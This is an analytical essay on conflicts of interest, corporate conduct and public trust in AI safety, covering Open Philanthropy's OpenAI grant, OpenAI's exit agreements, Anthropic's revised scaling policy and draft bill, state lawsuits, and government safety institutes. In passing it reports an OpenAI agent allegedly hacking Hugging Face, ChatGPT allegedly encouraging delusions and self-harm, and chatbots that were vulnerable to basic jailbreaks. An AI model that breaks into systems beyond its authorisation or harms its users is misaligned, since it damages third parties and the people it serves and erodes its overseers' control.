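The disclosure was unusually frank in naming specific ties. But it didn't let readers estimate how far the conflict had influenced the decision, which Cain thought they needed to do. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, relying largely on its technical advisers' views. Readers couldn't tell whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, or whether Karnofsky had stepped back from any part of the decision. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation before publication. That may have been a courtesy to check facts, but of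 the arrangements in Barrios and colleagues' survey, a company's right to review results reduced trust in a study the most.

Open Philanthropy presented its closeness to OpenAI partly as an advantage. It expected existing informal relationships between the two staffs to help them communicate, and it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to become "an extraordinarily important organization" if powerful AI arrived early. OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies, and people who knew its researchers well may have foreseen this sooner than outsiders could. However, the grant was meant to make OpenAI safer, and correctly predicting the company's importance is not evidence that the partnership did that.

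### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties

Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures. It also removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy made the change because its view of what information was important to share had evolved, and because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff who investigated grants still had to declare relevant relationships internally, and the people who approved grants had to consider those relationships before approving a grant. Open Philanthropy didn't want to rule out grants that involved a personal connection,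 because it believed it would then miss some of its best opportunities.

The privacy argument against disclosure is stronger than it may look, because disclosing a grantmaker's relationship also exposes the other person, who did not take a job awarding grants. A young researcher seeking a grant might have to let a funder publicly disclose whom she lives with or used to date. She might agree because she needs the money and regret it later, or she might not apply.

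These worries came up in February 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) presented a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that relied on outside donors. The draft treated a current romantic relationship or close family tie as sufficient cause for recusal. Sharing a house required public disclosure but not recusal, and an ordinary friendship required neither.

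Some commenters thought that past romances should never become public. Another warned that under a very exact policy, disclosing nothing also reveals information. If the rules require fund managers to disclose any close friendship with a grantee, a manager who discloses nothing reveals that a particular grantee isn't a close friend.

Others objected to secrecy. One commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy's policy "makes me trust their work significantly less", because any of its decisions might be biased. Readers of economics papers face the same problem when they can't tell which authors have conflicts of interest. The commenter also compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, because it mainly advised a few wealthy donors who could ask for private details. People who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, had only the published information.

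That comparison is a reasonable defence of Open Philanthropy for most of its grants, but a weaker one for the OpenAI grant, which gave Open Philanthropy's director a part in governing OpenAI. OpenAI's technology could affect people who would never be donors, and those non-donors had an interest in knowing how close he was to the people he would oversee.

*Criticism Thread*, a later discussion on the same forum, included a proposal that would protect privacy better. Without naming anyone, a funder could publish the share of its money in each field that goes to organisations whose leaders have, or once had, intimate relationships with its grant-makers. Readers could also use the figure to judge how often to expect a conflict. This would work best for a funder with many grants, since in a small field readers might identify the people from the total.

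Someone in the same thread claimed that close connections to Open Philanthropy's staff greatly improved an organisation's chances of funding. The evidence was a list of well-funded AI safety groups, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Without a comparison to the groups that Open Philanthropy turned down, the list can't show whether these groups were favoured or whether the field is concentrated there. One reply was that people who work on AI safety move to Berkeley to be near each other, share offices and parties, and end up friends with, or dating, the people who fund them.

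Hobbs, a commenter on Habryka's draft, suggested a compromise based on the Australian civil service. Staff would tell a third party inside the organisation about any tie that a reasonable outsider might think had influenced them. That person would decide what to do about it and keep a record, which would stay private unless someone raised a concern. Hobbs also proposed a "pub test", which the process passes if the customers of an average pub would find it legitimate rather than fishy. If the record is private, the process passes only if those customers believe that someone will open the record when a concern is raised.

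GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to Open Philanthropy, still publishes such ties in *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025. The page lists ties as minor as a former employee renting a flat from a board member of a charity that GiveWell funded. It also lists Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who sits on GiveWell's board. Two trustees who help select some of Anthropic's directors run organisations that GiveWell has funded, and Amodei recuses herself from board decisions about them and their organisations. GiveWell asks the public for donations, so it has more reason than Open Philanthropy to accept the loss of privacy for its staff.

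### What the written policies require

In February 2023, the blog post *Make CoI Policies Public* reported that Open Philanthropy's full conflict policy did not seem to be public. Open Philanthropy later published *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*. Under the policy, grant investigators had to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their work and update it at least once a year. The list covered relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of money. Lawyers reviewed it and could require an investigator to disclose a relationship to the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw. The choice depended partly on whether anyone else could do the review.

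The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, keeps almost all of this. It doesn't commit the organization to telling the public about any particular tie. It generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member's duty of loyalty can clash with a grant-maker's job, and suggests that they act as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, the main attraction of the 2017 partnership, is the kind of arrangement the policy now discourages, though it still allows exceptions.

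Both policies seem sensible as written, but outsiders can't see how often anyone withdrew from a decision, or how often the lawyers decided that telling a manager was enough. Publishing a yearly count of each outcome would show this without naming anybody.

AI evaluators handle conflicts of interest in different ways. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it. The published norms include no similar rule for an employee whose partner or best friend works at the company.

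### The dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that Christiano was about to join the new US AI Safety Institute, and that staff and scientists at its parent agency, NIST, had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should prioritize humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources, described only as having direct knowledge of the situation, one of whom alleged that officials had rushed the hiring. Christiano and the officials had not responded when the story appeared.

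Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) confirms that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April. The staff revolt remained much less certain. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still described the opposition as rumour that month, and quoted Raimondo's defence of her appointees as "the best in their fields".

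Few people doubted Christiano's qualifications. According to his official biography in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, he had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered work on training models with human feedback. He had also launched the evaluation project that became part of METR. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat on the record that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. They were used to careful measurement, and the institute had to evaluate hypothetical risks that nobody had an established way to measure.

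The reported complaint was about Christiano's beliefs, which are an awkward reason to exclude someone. Almost anyone who knows enough to test for catastrophic risks has an opinion about how likely they are, and someone convinced that the risks are negligible would also be biased. Barrios and colleagues found that political ties reduced readers' trust in researchers by some amount, but this is evidence about how readers react, not about the quality of the work.

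He had worked for OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that he shared a house with Dario Amodei, who by 2024 was running Anthropic. Both companies made models of the kind the institute existed to test. Whatever people thought of effective altruism, they could reasonably have asked who would make the final judgment on those two companies' models. The house-share seven years earlier may have had no influence at all, and the disclosure is not evidence that it did.

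### Expertise and shared blind spots

Habryka argued against frequent recusal on the grounds that usually only one or two members of the fund knew enough to assess a given grant, and those members were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or rely on their opinion. In the second case, the vote would look independent but would reflect the conflicted member's judgment.

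Critics replied that a recused member could still supply information, and that the others would then have to investigate more carefully. One noted that a recused US Supreme Court justice takes no part in the debate or the vote. If a fund needs a member's opinion, having that member give up only the vote may not change much.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tested this trade-off on reviewers of grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Li found that reviewers favoured applicants who worked in their own area, whether the projects were good or bad, but were also better at telling good projects from bad ones in that area. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing these reviewers with impartial ones could lower the quality of funded research.

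The invented evaluators used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule can show why. The conflicted evaluator passed half of all dangerous models, and his "safe" report raised a reader's confidence in a model from 80% to 89%. Suppose an impartial reviewer knows so little that he passes 70% of dangerous models, along with 95% of safe ones. His "safe" report would raise the reader's confidence only to 84%. The reader would do better to rely on the conflicted expert, though better still to find an expert without the conflict.

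Li's reviewers shared research interests with applicants, which is a different tie from living with them. Medical research also produces results that others can later judge, so a biased reviewer's mistakes eventually show. Expertise helps the funder, while some of the harm from bias falls on other people. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a rural college or a minority group may decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby". If that happens in AI safety, the field loses people who might have noticed problems that others missed.

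That loss matters because several reviewers protect the public much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both miss only 4%, and five will all miss about one in 3,000. Now suppose that 10% of dangerous models have a fault that none of the reviewers would think to look for, because they learned from the same people and worry about the same scenarios. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but two will both miss about 11%, and even a hundred will all miss 10%.

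A financial disclosure form would not reveal an assumption that all the reviewers share. They could all be honest, own no shares and have no friends at the company. They would not think to declare the assumption as an interest, because they see it as how the field works. Removing everyone with a friend at an AI company might not help either, if the replacements had read the same papers and applied to the same funders.

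Recusal suits cases where one identifiable person has a tie to one identifiable organisation. In September 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government-backed innovation agency, had taken a senior policy job at Anthropic. Anthropic said that he would recuse himself from any matters involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with the agency and the business ministry. This is easy to apply to a contract with Anthropic, but harder when a decision about a rival, or about AI research in general, could affect Anthropic without mentioning it.

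A better protection against shared assumptions is to include a competent reviewer who came to the subject another way. NIST already employed specialists in measurement, whose research Kaushik described as methodical and "highly grounded". They might have been less likely than Christiano's friends to miss the same things he did.

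## The conduct of AI companies and its effect on trust

A company's record shows what it did when keeping its word conflicted with its interests, while friendships and investments show only what might bias someone. People without technical training can often follow that record. The leading AI companies have made enough public promises about safety that outsiders can start checking them.

### OpenAI's board and its former staff

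On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and most of its directors were independent and held no shares. OpenAI had presented this structure as a way of keeping the company to its mission.

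OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Altman returned within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A law firm later reviewed the episode and found, according to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the former directors, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

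The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the removal last, so the independent board was a weaker safeguard than its legal powers suggested. Outsiders can't tell from these events who was right.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed only to keep his equity. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given his up so that he would not be bound by the agreement.

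These agreements made it harder to learn anything from former employees' silence. Suppose that a departing researcher who knew of a serious safety problem would speak out 50% of the time, and that one who knew of none would still complain 5% of the time. Silence would be 1.9 times as likely from the researcher who knew of no problem as from the one who did. If the fear of losing money cut those rates to 5% and 0.5%, silence would be only 1.05 times as likely, and outsiders could infer almost nothing from it. But people who had never heard of the agreements would still have found it reassuring.

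Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents in 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The provision dated from 2019, according to an executive's message reported in Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. On 23 May 2024, within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism, according to the message in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

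### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

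The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
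| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect models from theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper's two figures for theft differ because it gives Palantir, a data company, zero in one part and full marks in another. The labelling score is high partly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got full marks anyway. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

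The study's biggest limitation is that it measures what companies disclose. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose how would score zero for security, and it might have good reasons for secrecy. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should show how they keep them. They also gave a company credit for steps toward a commitment even when its other actions worked against that commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms can hide the sexual exploitation of children.

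The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. And a scorecard can test only the promises companies made. None of the 30 indicators covered what former employees could say, so OpenAI could come first even though its exit agreements had restricted criticism for most of the period.

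Later promises have proved hard to check too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, many based on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in a young field. They were more troubled that the commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

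Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a progress report six months after making a commitment. For the voluntary pledges that six companies made to the White House in September 2026, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. According to its original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared the new version with the old in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

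| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | In force | In force, whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
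| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Regular public reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, with some passages removed |

The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that testing had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. In a press statement quoted by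 Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic's defenders can point to a footnote in the earlier policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But few readers seem to have taken the promise as conditional. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had never described it to him that way. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

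Anthropic's account supports the critics on this point. Its announcement said that the company knew when drafting the original policy that some of the later safeguards might be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have included that warning when it made the promise.

Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It had voluntarily published a report on that model's sabotage risk, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work, but an outsider can't rule out that the prospect of crossing the threshold influenced the change.

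By Anthropic's own assessment, it never skipped a pause that the old policy required, and it withdrew the promise to pause before having to act on it. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred honesty to a commitment it wouldn't keep. Their comparison of the two policies seems right, but it also means that readers of the 2023 policy who believed the company would pause had trusted it too much.

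### A draft law as a test of belief

A company that says AI could be catastrophic should want laws that could stop any catastrophic model, including its own. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the bill contained proposals the company had advocated openly since June.

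Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws on AI, though not those on child safety or civil rights.

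Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for the evaluators. Under the draft, a court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security.

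AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would stop a company from refusing to pay because of a bad report, but the company could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy from eight months earlier. There the company wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments were adequate. Under the draft bill, evaluators would report their findings, and a judge would decide "without deference" to them or to the Commerce Department.

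Hashim concluded that business interests had won, though he partly accepts another possible explanation. In June the government had in effect forced Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, so Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary use of such powers. A company could sincerely want strong rules and also want a court to check the White House's power over it. But that concern explains the court's role better than it explains the lack of standards for evaluators.

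After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. The reply came within days, but critics were able to object only because the document had leaked. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company long seen as promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

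### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

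They also say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, citing its largely abandoned non-profit status and what they say is an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Their case also includes an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the alleged harms may predate that version. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had said the week before that some of the new protections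 didn't work as intended.

The eight state lawsuits alleging that OpenAI misled people are worth little more as evidence than one would be. The states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, and the complaints share long identical passages, so Goldman's point about experts who copy one another applies. The attorneys general in these states are also elected, and seven of the eight are Republicans, so they may gain politically from suing an unpopular company.

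Those eight are not the only evidence that states are worried. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Texas has sued both OpenAI and Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Bonta had evidently not made up his mind against OpenAI at the start, since he had earlier said he was "encouraged" by its response to a suit over a teenager's suicide (Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

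These are still allegations. They may prove most useful to the public if the courts make OpenAI hand over internal documents, which is how people eventually learned the purpose of the tobacco industry's research council.

### Whether such events change opinion

Officials often assume that AI companies' conduct affects public trust. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI that recent deaths had "rightly shaken" Americans' confidence in the company and its industry, according to Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. After the Hugging Face incident, the Iowa Attorney General's Office claimed that OpenAI's vague response had led to public distrust. Neither claim came with polling, and polls that ask the same question over time don't clearly support them.

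| Event | Date | Polls from around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board crisis and exit agreements | November 2023 and May 2024 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose between 2023 and 2025 (Gallup) |
| The attorneys general's letter about deaths | September 2025 | Trust in the AI industry peaked a month later (Morning Consult) |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Gallup) |
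| OpenAI's agent hacks Hugging Face | July 2026 | Favourable views of AI rose from 42% in early September to 46% in early October (Navigator) |

The one fall in the table doesn't show that Anthropic reduced trust, because Gallup asked about businesses of every kind and much else happened that year. The rises don't show that the events were harmless either, since trust might have risen further without them. Navigator polled before the October lawsuits, so its results can't show their effect.

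Ordinary polls would probably miss the effect of most such events. Suppose a fifth of Americans hear about a company's broken promise and a tenth of those stop trusting it, so trust falls by two percentage points. If trust is at about 25%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of nearly four points between two polls of 1,000 people each. A pollster would need more than 7,000 people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting the fall.

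A better study would question the same people before and after an event, as Eiser and his colleagues happened to do with Chernobyl. It would ask about trust in the company involved, by name, and in an uninvolved rival. If trust in both fell equally, the cause would probably be something that affected the whole industry. Researchers can't predict a scandal, but they could survey the same panel regularly so that they have answers from before one occurs.

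General distrust of technology firms probably explains much of the low trust in AI companies. Pew found low confidence in tech leaders of every kind, and the public was already wary of AI developers before any of the events described here. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AI does worse than most industries in Morning Consult's tracking and the reputations of individual AI companies vary widely. Pollsters could separate general distrust of technology firms from distrust specific to AI companies by asking the same people about an AI developer and an ordinary software firm.

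### Measures meant to earn trust

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed attempt by a company to explain its decisions. They cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells, and give its reasons for continuing. Williams and Freund welcomed this but noted that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Independent review becomes compulsory only when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a lot from the report. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors.

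Risk reports will probably help most if they admit failures, judging by research on scientists who disclose flaws in their work. Anthropic made a similar admission in 2024, when it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. But a company risks little by admitting small failings, and most people will never read a risk report. Specialists may be the main audience, as they were for companies' promises not to interfere with research.

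Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but a company's general support for it is a weak signal, because a company with no intention of accepting strict rules can express it as easily as one that means it. Support for a specific rule that would cost the company money or slow a launch is more informative, and readers can check it against the text of a bill. General support can also backfire, as it did with Anthropic's draft. People who had believed the company's general statements found the details weaker than they expected, and some were angrier than they might have been with a company that had never asked for regulation.

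Legal liability was the most popular measure in Anthropic's survey, but that doesn't show that it would make people trust the companies. The closest experimental evidence is Church and Kuang's work on punishing biased advisers, but investors in that experiment could count on the punishment succeeding, whereas someone who sues an AI company may wait years and lose. Even so, liability has an advantage over reports and statements of support, because it gives a company a reason to be careful whether or not the public believes what it says.

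## The independence of safety institutes and outside evaluators

A promise about AI safety is easier to believe when someone outside the company can check it, but outside evaluators depend on people who can influence them. They need money, and a client can hire another auditor next year. They need the company's permission to see an unreleased model, and the company can withhold its next one. Many of their best recruits have worked for AI companies and can find it hard to criticise former colleagues. A government institute also answers to politicians, and a minister can dismiss its director.

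| | Who pays | How it gets to see models | Links to AI companies' staff | Who controls what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Congress | Voluntary agreements | Led for four days by a former Anthropic researcher | The Commerce Department and the White House |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | Senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The institute and its ministers, within its agreements with companies |
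| METR | Donors | Company permission | Strong social ties, by METR's own account | METR, after the company's redactions |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Probably the companies | Company permission | No rule | No rule |

METR takes no fees from AI companies and doesn't report to any government minister, but it sees only what a company agrees to show it. Congress funds CAISI, so no company can cut off its money, but in 2026 the White House showed how much control it had over the institute's leaders and reports.

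### The American institute in 2026

In April the AI researcher Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, became head of the American institute, then called CAISI, but he lost the job four days later. Many people attribute his removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, according to an August letter from House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The motive is unconfirmed, and Ro Khanna, the congressman who signed the letter, asked the Commerce Department to explain the removal.

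It was fair to ask about Burns's past, since the institute tests Anthropic's models. But if officials feared that he would favour Anthropic, he could have recused himself and left decisions about its models to a colleague. Recusal would not have helped if the government simply disliked his former employer. If that dislike was the reason, other specialists will learn that a job at the institute depends on the White House's view of their former company. A recruit from a company the White House favours would have just as strong a conflict of interest but might keep the job.

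The White House also limited what the institute could tell the public. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the institute had orders to stop publishing its test findings, and linked the change to growing concern about national security. A presidential order of 2 June also set up a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

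There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital network would help anyone who wanted to do the same. That reason doesn't apply to everything the institute reportedly stopped publishing. Khanna complained that it no longer released findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those findings would be of little use to a hacker, and the administration's own AI plan had told the institute to study the subject.

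The American institute didn't stop publishing completely. In July it and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The American institute could therefore still publish bad news about a Chinese model's hacking, even though national security might seem to rule that subject out. When it publishes nothing about an American model, a reader can't tell whether it found nothing wrong, didn't run the test or wasn't allowed to report the result.

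When evaluators don't publish their findings, companies can describe them instead. Three weeks after the Journal's report, Anthropic announced that government researchers had found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Such second-hand verdicts matter more when evaluators are banned from publishing, and a company has little reason to pass on the unfavourable ones.

Members of both parties objected to the ban. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Khanna, a Democrat, asked why officials had blocked reports and why the institute had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.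 Both men wrote mostly about competition with China and said little about whether Americans could rely on tests of American models.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, while Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November the institute still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in.

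By then the institute's staff were also moving closer to the White House. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would go to work there, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The following month the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that institute officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said critics feared the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the institute could gain influence and perhaps money. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the institute.

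The year's events show how little protects the institute. Its leaders had no secure term of office, and no law required it to publish. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because a formal instruction to hold back a report at least leaves a document that Congress can ask for. None of this shows that anyone changed a test result, and much of the account rests on anonymous sources, although Fall's resignation and the lack of a permanent director are matters of record.

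### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has been more stable than its American counterpart, with about eight times the budget. It has used some of that money to compete for staff, advertising salaries of up to £145,000 for technical jobs. That is far above ordinary civil service pay, though leading AI companies can pay several times as much.

High pay helps the institute hire people who understand the newest models. Several of them came from the companies it tests and can go back. A tester who hopes to join Google DeepMind in two years has a reason not to annoy it, even if she has never worked there. Civil service rules can restrict a departing official's next job, but strict limits would put off the specialists the institute most needs.

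The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. In April 2024, five months after companies agreed at a summit in Britain to let governments test their systems, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute access before release. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. Voluntary access can work, but the institute has to keep the companies willing. Access could also fail for reasons unrelated to the companies or the institute, as the American government showed when it temporarily asked developers to withhold unreleased models.

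The institute's reliance on companies' cooperation may affect what it publishes. In May 2024 it reported that all five chatbots it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colours. The results gave researchers some information about the state of safeguards but could not help a hospital choose between two chatbots. The institute has since published reports on named models. A company that dislikes such a report can still be slower to cooperate next time, and the public would have no way of knowing.

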